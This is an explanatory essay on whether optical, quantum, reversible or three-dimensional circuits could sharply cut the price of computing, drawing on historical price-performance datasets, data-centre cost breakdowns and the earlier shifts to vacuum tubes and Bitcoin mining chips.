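# Could optical, quantum, reversible or three-dimensional circuits cause a sudden fall in the price of computing?

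## How the price of computing has fallen, and what would count as a break

The price of computing is what a buyer pays for a given amount of calculation. It has fallen for more than eighty years, and forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence are usually based on it continuing to fall at its past rate. In recent decades the fall has come mostly from one technology, CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a way of building logic out of silicon transistors that almost every processor now uses. Chipmakers have kept shrinking the transistors and fitting more of them on a chip.

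Several other kinds of hardware might one day do the same work for less. Optical processors calculate with light. Quantum computers store information in quantum states and can solve certain problems in far fewer steps. Reversible circuits avoid erasing information and recover most of the energy used to switch them. Three-dimensional circuits stack working layers. In her 2020 forecast of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed all four as possible sources of later gains. Whether any of them could cause a sudden fall in the price of computing depends on how fast the price is already falling.

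Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. Price-performance is the amount of computation that one dollar buys, and hardware datasets mostly give it as FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. To convert that to FLOP per dollar, one multiplies by the machine's working life in seconds and by its utilisation, which is the share of its peak rate that a real program achieves. For example, a $30,000 chip with an assumed peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a working life of three years and a utilisation of 40% would perform about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP over its life, or 1.3 × 10^18 per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity.

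Accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, roughly fit that description. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, handles fewer and more varied instructions. The main kinds of accelerator are GPUs, which began as graphics chips, and Google's TPUs.

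### The long record

In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the Yale economist William Nordhaus gathered price and performance figures for 107 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2001. No single performance test fits them all, so he combined several into one unit, the "MIPS equivalent" (MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second). He then calculated each device's cost per operation from its capital and running costs. That cost hardly changed before 1940. From 1940 to 2001, performance per dollar grew by an average of 55% a year, or roughly tenfold every five years.

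Prices fell more slowly than average in the 1960s and 1970s. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade regression gives price declines of 50% a year for the 1940s, 41% for the 1950s, 17% for the 1960s, 23% for the 1970s and just under 60% from 1980 on. These appear to be logarithmic rates (so 17% means that the natural logarithm of the price fell by 0.17 a year), because they come near his overall total only if read that way. A tenfold fall would take about fourteen years at the 1960s rate and about four at the 1980s rate. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) expanded the collection to 253 devices and found a similar pattern, with logarithmic rates of 37% a year for 1945–1980 and 64% afterwards. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

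Other datasets broadly agree on the long-run trend, though the rate depends on the unit. The research group AI Impacts compared four of them. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports a 2008 finding by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP per dollar every 7.7 years. The 95% confidence intervals, 5.3 to 5.9 years and 6.5 to 9.2 years, do not overlap, so the price of running instructions probably did fall faster than the price of floating-point arithmetic. The agreement among the datasets is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four rest on a list of machines by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts suspected that the other two draw on similar sources.

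The price of computing then fell more slowly. Using prices from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts estimated that it was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or halving every three to five. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and also found a slowdown, which was severe for CPUs. The paper prints its rates as percentages, but they are base-ten logarithms times a hundred, so "19.5" means 0.195 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. At the 2000–2005 rate, its average CPU price would fall tenfold in about 5 years, compared with 11 years at the 2005–2015 rate and some 70 years at the 2015–2022 rate. GPU prices also fell more slowly, but the time for a tenfold fall rose only from 7 years to 12.

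The best source on recent trends is Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware. For each quarter, its analysts divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still lists the 49% figure.

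The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, moved its customers to its Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison on the same page gives some support to the 49% estimate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

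| Series | What it measures | Period | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | MIPS equivalent | 1940–2001 | about 5 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Computations per second | 1945–1980 | 6.2 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Computations per second | 1980–2006 | 3.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | Long run, to 2008 | 5.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP | Long run, to 2008 | 7.7 |
| AI Impacts | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 10–16 |
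| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 2015–2022 | about 70 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit FLOP/s | 2015–2022 | about 12 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, peak bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

The price of a given AI capability falls much faster than these prices of computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on leading benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year, because better algorithms and market forces add to the gains from hardware.

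### Why the measured rate depends on the unit

Much of the table's apparent slump after 2010 and recovery after 2023 comes from the way people count, though some of it may be real.

The number format matters most for accelerators. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. This keeps old and new chips comparable, but AI training now mostly uses shorter numbers, which chips can multiply faster and which chip designers have put much of their effort into. According to Epoch AI, raw operations per second have grown by only around 20% a year, and further gains have come from shorter formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply matrices. A 32-bit series leaves out most of those gains. Counting operations in whatever format is fastest would include them, but it would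 also count a multiplication of two 8-bit numbers as equal to one of two 32-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's 49% uses a compromise between these measures. Its unit multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the width of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10^16, and so does one that performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Adding tensor cores therefore raises a chip's score, but doubling its speed by halving the width of the numbers does not. This probably explains much of the gap between the P100–GB300 comparison and the slow 32-bit rates for some of the same years. A new kind of processor that can only handle short numbers will look far cheaper on a plain count of operations than on Epoch AI's measure.

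Most of these series also use peak rates from specification sheets. A program's actual speed depends on memory, the links between chips and software as well, and a new design tends to be weak in all of these at first. If it offered ten times the peak FLOP/s per dollar at a quarter of the utilisation, its buyers would get 2.5 times as much computation for their money. Measuring real programs avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which programs are chosen. Nordhaus compared two test suites on the same thirty personal computers over eleven months of 1998 and 1999. Performance improved by 38% a year on one suite and by 24% on the other, and he got no useful answer when he asked the publishers why.

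Coyle and Hampton's CPU figures show the same thing on a larger scale. Their "rate" benchmarks measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, and their "speed" benchmarks measure how long it takes to complete one task. The many cores in modern CPUs improve rate scores but often do little for speed scores. After 2015 the price of integer throughput kept falling, at a rate of tenfold in about twenty years, while the price of floating-point speed on a single task rose by some 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suspect that demand from AI and other heavy users, and the chip shortages after 2020, contributed to that rise. The figure of 70 years deserves little weight by itself because it averages over benchmarks that moved in opposite directions.

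The measured fall in price depends on the mix of chips too. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into one index, but they had no data on how much people used each type, so they had to assume the shares. If GPUs made up 5% of the index by 2022, the combined price was falling at a rate that would take about 54 years to cut it tenfold, compared with 12 years if GPUs made up half.

Finally, the measured price of computing depends on whose price is used. Purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data notes of its own chart. Rental prices include all of these, plus the provider's profit, which can shrink without any change in the hardware. The British cloud prices in Coyle and Hampton's study fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. Purchase prices also mix costs with profit margins. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers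 pay, including Nvidia's high margin, but values Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those firms pay their manufacturers, because until recently neither sold its chips to outsiders. Part of the apparent price advantage of Google's TPUs comes from this difference in accounting.

### What counts as a break

Because the trend is so uneven, we need a rule for telling an ordinary good year from a break. AI Impacts developed one for a survey of technological history. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten events that it judged to be robust jumps of more than a century's progress. The rule measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In a simple example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain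 would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it reaches ten years and large if it reaches a hundred. It reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, because a point that lies off a line through sparse or noisy data is not very surprising.

Prices fall by percentages, so we can measure progress in halvings. If the price halves every T years, then n years of progress cut it by a factor of 2^(n/T), and a fall by a factor of F equals T × log₂F years of progress. With a halving time of 2.5 years, which is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's long-run rate for FLOP per dollar, ten years contain four halvings. An invention that delivered ten years of progress at once would therefore cut the price 16-fold. A large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense is a hundred years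 of progress at once, or forty halvings. Since 2^40 is about 10^12, a new kind of hardware would have to make computing about a trillion times cheaper in one step to qualify. For comparison, Nordhaus estimated the whole improvement from hand calculation to the computers of 2006 at a factor of about seven trillion.

The 16-fold figure assumes that the new machine appears immediately after the last ordinary one. If it appears two years later, the rule subtracts those two years, so the machine must deliver twelve years of progress to score ten, which requires a 28-fold fall in price.

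The yardstick also moves with the trend. The slower the price was falling before, the less an invention has to do:

| Earlier trend | Halving time | Ten years' progress at once | Size of a 16-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips since 2023, Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 54-fold | 7 years |
| Round figure | 2.5 years | 16-fold | 10 years |
| Slow end of the 2011–2017 range, AI Impacts | 4.8 years | 4-fold | 19 years |
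| CPUs, 2015–2022, Coyle and Hampton | 21 years | 1.4-fold | 86 years |

The same invention would thus represent only seven years of progress at the current rate for AI chips, but nearly a century at the recent rate for CPUs. The bottom row is close to absurd, since a CPU that gave buyers 40% more for their money would already count as a ten-year break. For accelerators, the main difficulty is that the trend is uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year implies a fall of between 22-fold and 159-fold over ten years, so a claimed 50-fold gain might or might not qualify.

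Ordinary progress in chips comes in much smaller steps than any of these. The GB300 offers about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, which dominated sales in 2023. At the current rate, that is two years of progress. Chips from the same period can differ far more. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had 18 times the performance per dollar of the H20, which Nvidia had cut down to comply with American export rules, though both chips were standard CMOS. A company selling a new processor could therefore pass the 16-fold mark by choosing the H20 for comparison.

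## What a new technology must change to make a computation cheaper

A buyer of computing pays for chips, and also for the servers around them, a network, a building, cooling and electricity. Dividing all of this by the number of operations the machines perform gives the cost of one operation:

cost per operation = (hardware + energy + building, cooling and network) / (peak rate × utilisation × lifetime)

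The cost per operation is everything the owner spends over the life of the hardware, divided by the number of operations it performs. Because buildings outlast chips, analysts usually convert each purchase into a yearly charge, much like a loan repayment, and divide the yearly total by one year's operations.

### The equation for a current data centre

Epoch AI has published a model of this kind for a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment. The site uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 Blackwell GPUs. The yearly charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and network equipment and 13% for buildings. The site's total cost, including all other expenses, is $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and a 14% overhead for cooling and power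 losses.

To convert this into a cost per operation, we need the number of chips. The online post *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* gives about 400,000 for a 1 GW site. That gigawatt includes cooling, which Epoch AI counts separately, so Epoch AI's site would hold perhaps 450,000 chips, each costing about $19,000 a year. The B200, a chip of the same generation, has a peak rate of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to Dongarra, Reed and Gannon in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*. Quantum Frontier's *We wouldn't build a GPU today* calls 50% of the advertised rate acceptable and 70% very good. If we assume an average of 40% over the year, to allow for some idle hours, each chip performs 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

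The bottom half of the equation is less certain than the top. Epoch AI's estimate of yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years, on the grounds that data-centre GPUs often last no longer. Utilisation varies widely too. Quantum Frontier cites a benchmark of 3,500 GPUs at eleven cloud providers, in which one buyer could get nearly 1.8 times as much output per dollar as another renting the same model of chip.

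A chip's useful life also depends on the hardware that follows it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted the value that hardware lost during a training run as part of the run's cost. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips do the same work for less. They estimated by this method that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, including energy, on hardware that had cost $800 million to buy. A sudden fall in the price of computing would destroy much of the value of existing hardware. Buyers who expected the fall would want to recover their money sooner, so the price of computing could rise shortly before it fell.

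### Where the money goes

Cottier and colleagues found that, for frontier models released up to the end of 2023, accelerator chips made up 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the server 29%, and the network between servers 17%, leaving about a tenth for energy. Their breakdown has no line for the cost of the building.

Estimates by the investment research firm Bernstein fill that gap for Blackwell sites. GPUs account for about 39% of the cost of building one, as Techflie (2025) reported, and mechanical and electrical systems for close to a third, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The dollar figures in that article imply a total of roughly $33 billion per gigawatt. Applying Epoch AI's yearly charges to Bernstein's split gives the following:

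| Part | Purchase cost per GW | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $13 billion | $3.1 billion | 36% |
| Other servers, storage and network | $9 billion | $2.2 billion | 26% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $11 billion | $1.4 billion | 17% |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, land, water | | $1.2 billion | 14% |

The last row is what remains of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion, so it also includes any mismatch between the two sets of estimates. The shares could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

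The next generation of sites costs more, but the costs divide up in much the same way. In Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn gives figures for a site with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. It would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which is 69% of the $47 billion. Electricity would cost $1.3 billion a year and depreciation would be about six times that, so electricity would be a seventh of the two together. This is twice Epoch AI's figure, mostly because a $1.3 billion bill implies either more expensive power (about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour at full load) or a larger site. A fair range for energy's share seems to be 7% to 14%.

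### Two limits on the saving

If energy makes up a share e of the cost of computing, making energy free would make computing 1/(1 − e) times cheaper. That is 1.25 times cheaper at a share of 20%, 1.17 times at 14% and 1.08 times at 7%. If the building and all the equipment for power and cooling also became free, computing at a Blackwell site would still be only about 1.3 times cheaper.

A more efficient processor would cut only part of the electricity bill. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs draw about 41% of a site's power at peak load. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, network switches, cooling and losses. Cooling would use less power if the GPUs gave off less heat, but the memory and switches outside the GPUs would still need power.

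The other limit is arithmetic's share of the cost. If that share is f and arithmetic becomes s times cheaper, the total cost falls to (1 − f) + f/s of what it was, so the computation becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times cheaper. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the same argument about the running time of programs. Even if arithmetic were free, the computation would become only 1/(1 − f) times cheaper. A 16-fold fall, which marks a ten-year break at the long-run rate, therefore requires f to be at least 15/16, or 94%. The 54-fold fall needed at the recent rate for AI chips requires f to be at least 98%.

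| Share of cost that the technology reduces | That part ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (the GPUs) | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 62% (all computing equipment) | 2.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 94% | 6.4-fold | 14-fold | 16-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

The share f in this table covers every cost that falls per operation, which can include the cost of parts the new technology doesn't change. If a chip performs ten times as many operations as its predecessor for the same price and power, the building, the network and the staff also serve ten times as many operations. Every cost per operation then falls tenfold, and f is 1. Ordinary new generations of chips lower the price of computing partly in this way. But it works only if the memory and the network can supply data ten times as fast. If they can't, the peak rate rises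 but utilisation falls, and the buyer gains little.

### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

A circuit has to charge a wire to send a bit along it, and a longer wire takes more energy to charge. The wires inside a multiplier are a few micrometres long, while a number fetched from memory comes from a separate chip, millimetres or centimetres away.

Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than computing with it. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy to switch one modern transistor at 30 to 50 attojoules (10^-18 joules). A multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum, requires thousands of these switches and takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules (10^-12 joules). Fetching a single number from memory can take hundreds of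 picojoules, so designers build chips to use each fetched number many times.

Mamaluy and colleagues also give 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for whole GPU or TPU systems. That looks too high for the newest ones, since the figures above for a GB200 site work out at about 4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, including cooling. Mamaluy's range may include older machines and longer number formats. Still, specialists commonly believe that moving data now uses more energy than arithmetic. Dongarra and colleagues say so, as does *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by thirty researchers from universities and industry. Both are position papers, so they are better evidence of what engineers believe than of the exact ratio.

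Moving data takes time as well. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set by training, fills 140 gigabytes when each is stored in 16 bits. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip must read all of them. A B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, so Quantum Frontier calculates that it can write at most 57 tokens a second. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.4% of the chip's peak rate, so a multiplier a hundred times faster would not raise this limit.

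Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. On these figures, a B200 would need about 280 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the bottleneck, ignoring the memory that each user's own text takes up. Training processes large batches of text together and usually gets much closer to the chip's peak speed, so the value of cheaper arithmetic depends heavily on the job.

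Memory bandwidth is falling further behind 8-bit arithmetic but has gained on 16-bit arithmetic. The analyst firm Creative Strategies finds that the capital cost of peak 8-bit arithmetic is falling quickly across new platforms, and that of memory bandwidth much more slowly. In the specifications that Dongarra and colleagues list, the peak 16-bit rate rises 1.8-fold from the B200 to Vera Rubin, while memory bandwidth rises 2.75-fold.

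A B200 chip costs Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of this, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, for $1,100. The logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, account for less than 15%, or under $1,000. If a new technology made these dies free but still needed the same memory and packaging, the cost of producing the chip would fall by less than 15%.

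### When power or heat is the limit

The limit on savings from energy holds only if an operator can buy as much electricity as it wants at the going price, and in 2026 many cannot. S&P Global's *AI won't solve its own energy problem* (2026) reports that Dominion Energy, the utility serving the largest cluster of American data centres, had 70 GW of pending connection requests, three times the amount in early 2025. In the busiest markets a connection could take more than six years. Quantum Frontier describes $2 billion campuses standing idle while their owners wait for $40 million transformer orders.

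If a site has a fixed supply of power and a new kind of circuit needs a tenth of the energy per operation, how much more the site can compute depends on what limited the old hardware.

If heat limited the old chips' speed, the new ones can run up to ten times faster. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs already draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack outside AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and needs liquid cooling. At ten times the speed, every cost in the equation, including hardware, is spread over ten times as many operations. This is the only case in which lower energy use alone could cause a very large fall in price. It requires circuits that can switch ten times faster and memory that can keep up.

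If the chips were already running at full speed, the operator has to buy ten times as many to use the power it has saved. The site's output rises tenfold, but each operation needs as much hardware as before. The price per operation falls only about 1.3-fold, because only electricity, the building and the power equipment become cheaper per operation. An operator who already owns chips that it cannot power does better, because it can switch them on without buying more.

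Scarce power also makes efficiency worth more than the electricity it saves. An operator paying $8.5 billion a year for a site would lose far more by leaving it idle than by paying double for electricity. Chip companies therefore advertise efficiency. NVIDIA claims ten times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for the GB200 racks, citing a test by the cloud provider CoreWeave. The test used a single language model, and the peak 16-bit rate per chip rose only 1.8-fold, so most of the gain must come from other sources, such as memory, links, software or shorter number formats.

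The power shortage may not last long enough to help a technology that is still in the laboratory. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) argues that companies able to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, if necessary by building their own gas turbines. His example is xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Dongarra and colleagues, however, point out that operators can build a data centre within months, while new power stations and transmission lines often take much longer, so the power budget is often settled years before anyone chooses the hardware.

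### Cost and selling price

A cheaper way of making chips lowers the price of computing only if the seller passes on the saving. The newsletter Street Signal estimates that memory accounts for 45% of the production cost of Nvidia's B200 chip but only 8.2% of its assumed selling price. This implies a price of about $35,000 for a chip that costs $6,400 to make. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. If Nvidia's gross margin is 70%, as Bernstein assumes, nearly 30% of the cost of building an AI data centre becomes Nvidia's gross profit.

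Suppose a new process halved the cost of making a B200. The saving would be $3,200, and even if Nvidia passed on all of it, the price would fall by only 9%. While customers are queuing for chips, Nvidia has little reason to pass on any of it. A newcomer with one small factory and a processor that was much cheaper to make would also have little reason to cut prices. It could sell everything it made at slightly below Nvidia's price and keep the difference until its output grew or a competitor arrived.

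High margins also protect the incumbent. Nvidia could cut the price of a B200 to a third and still keep a gross margin of about 45%, so a newcomer has to beat the cost of making the chip, not just its current price. A price war could make chips suddenly cheaper without any new technology, but even if Nvidia sold its GPUs at cost, the total cost of computing at a Blackwell site would fall by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4.

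Shortages of parts raise the price of computing. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* reports that the construction boom has caused shortages of memory, processors and storage, and that large data centers cost $45 to $55 billion per gigawatt. A 20% rise in the price of memory adds about $580 to the cost of Nvidia's B200 processor, which is less than 2% of its selling price, so Nvidia can absorb it. For a rival selling a $10,000 processor with the same memory, the increase would be nearly 6% of the selling price. The maker of any new processor that relies on this kind of memory has to compete for it with the richest buyers in the market.

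Early production costs can also mislead, because new processes generally start with more defects than mature ones. Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of the B200's large logic dies work, and that between 65% and 95% of finished packages pass testing. When a package fails, the dies and memory inside it are wasted. If only 20% of the dies worked instead of 60%, each good die would cost three times as much, and a design that was cheaper in the long run could look like a failure in its first years.

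### Four questions for each candidate

These points reduce to four questions to ask of any new kind of hardware:

1. Which part of the cost does it change? Reversible circuits aim at the energy of computing, and optical processors at its energy and speed. Circuits built in layers shorten the distance between memory and logic. Quantum computers reduce the number of operations that certain problems need, so for them the fair comparison is the price of a solved problem.
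2. By how much? The answer should cover the whole system, at the utilisation that real programs reach, against the best ordinary chip on sale at the time. Two makers of chips that compute with random thermal noise claim efficiency gains of up to 1,000-fold, but Quantum Frontier warns that they chose their own baselines and that no independent benchmark exists.
3. For what share of the workload? Amdahl's law applies here too. Quantum Frontier cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that running finished models takes two-thirds of AI computing in 2026. A device that did all of that work for nothing, and could not train models, would make AI computing as a whole three times cheaper.
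4. Do factories and software for it exist? Quantum Frontier's list of what new hardware tends to lack includes a compiler, a debugger, design tools for chipmakers and a second supplier. Nvidia has spent some twenty years on its own software, although AI tools that translate programs between chips are beginning to make switching easier.

The last question matters largely because a bad answer takes time to fix. If ordinary AI chips keep improving at 49% a year, a new technology with a tenfold advantage in the laboratory would lose that advantage in less than six years unless it improved too.

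## Two earlier changes of technology: electronic computers and Bitcoin mining chips

Computing has changed its basic technology several times, and two of those changes came with unusually fast falls in price. In the 1940s, engineers replaced the moving parts of calculators with vacuum tubes. The price of computing had barely fallen for decades, and the main effect of the change was that it began to fall faster from year to year. Between 2009 and 2013, Bitcoin miners switched from ordinary processors to chips that can perform only one calculation. The result was much closer to a sudden drop in price, but only for that calculation.

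### From gears to vacuum tubes

Until the 1940s, most calculating machines worked by turning wheels. Some machines from 1939 onwards used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. A vacuum tube switches by controlling a stream of electrons. It has no moving parts, so it can switch thousands of times faster than a relay. The first vacuum-tube machine in Nordhaus's 2007 data dates from 1942.

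The table shows his median machine for each period. One computation is roughly the work a person does by hand in a second. The yearly rates are logarithmic.

| Period | Speed (by hand = 1) | Cost of a million computations (2006 dollars) | Yearly fall in cost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 | |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 | 3.8% |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 | 1.1% |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | $26 | 5.3% |
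| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | $0.76 | 38.9% |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | $0.034 | 42.7% |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | $0.0006 | 31.1% |

(Nordhaus's own table prints $76.40 for the 1950s, but his yearly rates only work with $0.76.)

In the 1940s, the typical machine became 94 times faster, but the cost of a computation fell only 3.6-fold because each second on the new, more expensive machines cost about 26 times as much. Over the following decade, the cost of a computation fell much further, dropping 34-fold in about nine years.

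In Nordhaus's regression, the price of computing fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall, and by 45% a year in the decade after. His test dates the break to 1944, though the data can't distinguish that year from its neighbours. The regression can't show whether the price dropped suddenly or only started falling faster, because it fits straight segments that join at the ends and so can find only changes of slope. It would have spread a sudden drop in 1944 over the surrounding years.

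The 3.6-fold fall between the medians remains, and the number of years of progress it represents depends on the earlier trend. At 1.1% a year, the fall would have taken about 115 years. The typical machines of the two periods are about 24 years apart, so the fall would count as a discontinuity of about 90 years under AI Impacts' rule. In the earlier version of his paper, Nordhaus put the gain over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold, and at that rate the discontinuity would be about 30 years. AI Impacts took a rate of tenfold every twenty years from another dataset. If that rate is right, there was no discontinuity, because 24 years of ordinary progress would have cut the price by more than 3.6-fold.

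The data are too poor to settle this. Nordhaus warns that estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as a factor of three, so measurement error could account for most of the fall. The change of slope, however, is far too large for measurement error to explain.

The change of slope alone would have made a forecast badly wrong. Someone who extrapolated the prewar trend of 1.1% would have expected the price to fall about 1.4-fold by the 1950s, but it fell 120-fold.

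The new technology had far more room to improve than the old one, which had almost none left. Before 1940, the median machine ran at less than one cycle a second. The median rose to 25,000 in the 1940s and a million by the 1960s. The way computers were organised also improved at about the same time. ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, had to be rewired by hand for each new kind of calculation, but computers that stored their programs in memory soon made this unnecessary. Today's candidates would find it harder to replace the existing technology, because it is still improving quickly.

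### Transistors and integrated circuits

Engineers also replaced the vacuum tube with the transistor, and transistor computers appear in Nordhaus's data from 1956. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, spread during the 1960s, and in 1971 Intel put a whole processor on one chip. Each of these changed the hardware more than most of what chipmakers have done since, but it is hard to find any of them in the price curve.

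The price fell only slightly more slowly from 1955 (42% a year) and from 1965 (36%), and both changes in slope are smaller than their standard errors. The decade of slowest decline (22%) came shortly after the first microprocessor, and the decade of fastest decline (74%) began fourteen years after it.

One likely reason is that buyers start to switch when a new technology offers only slightly more for their money, so the best available price hardly changes at that point. Old and new machines also overlapped for years; Nordhaus's data include vacuum-tube computers up to 1961, five years after the first transistor machines. The new technologies probably kept the price falling beyond what the old ones could have achieved, but a forecaster who simply extended the trend would already have predicted that continued fall.

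The price of computing can fall suddenly only if the new technology is far ahead of the old one when it goes on sale. Bitcoin mining chips came close to meeting this condition.

### How Bitcoin mining got its own chips

Bitcoin is a digital currency that started in 2009. Its miners compete for new coins and transaction fees by guessing. For each guess, a machine runs a block of data through SHA-256, a fixed procedure that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and checks whether the result is low enough to win. Each run is called a hash. A failed guess doesn't help with the next one, so miners can win more often only by computing more hashes.

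Bitcoin miners first used CPUs, then GPUs, and then FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which are manufactured for a single task, went on public sale in 2013. By September 2014, CoinDesk reported that ASICs had ended mining with GPUs and FPGAs.

MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*, a timeline on a small website, gives the energy use of some of these devices:

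| Date | Device | Type | Hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | ZTEX 1.15y | FPGA | 32 million |
| Mid-2013 | Block Erupter USB | ASIC | 134 million |
| 2026 | Antminer S23 | ASIC | about 111 billion |

The site advertises an improvement of about 827,000-fold since 2013, but it overstates the Block Erupter's energy use by a factor of a thousand. That device computes 336 million hashes a second on 2.5 watts, or 7,440 joules per trillion hashes, so the real improvement is about 830-fold.

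The best evidence on cost is indirect. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared mining chips by hashes per second per square millimetre of silicon. Factories charge by the wafer, so a chip's area is a rough guide to the cost of making it. But wafers from newer processes cost more, so the gain per dollar is smaller than the gain per square millimetre.

They mainly wanted to separate gains due to better design from gains due to better transistors. Using the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, they built a model that predicts a chip's speed from only its transistors and its power supply. If a chip is ten times faster than an older one and the model predicts a fivefold gain, the remaining factor of two must come from design.

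The best mining ASICs in the data computed about 600,000 times as many hashes per square millimetre as the baseline CPU, an AMD Athlon 64. Improvements after the first ASICs account for a factor of about 510, so the earlier moves from CPU to GPU to FPGA to ASIC must have brought a gain of roughly a thousandfold. Nearly all of that earlier gain came from specialisation rather than better transistors, because the first ASICs used an old 130-nanometre process, no finer than those AMD used for the Athlon 64.

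If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, a thousandfold fall takes 25 years. If Bitcoin miners' gain per dollar was as large as their gain per square millimetre, they got a fall of that size in about four years, a discontinuity of about 21 years. The gain came in several steps, though, and some were modest. The Block Erupter, for example, used about a quarter as much energy per hash as the FPGA board of 2011.

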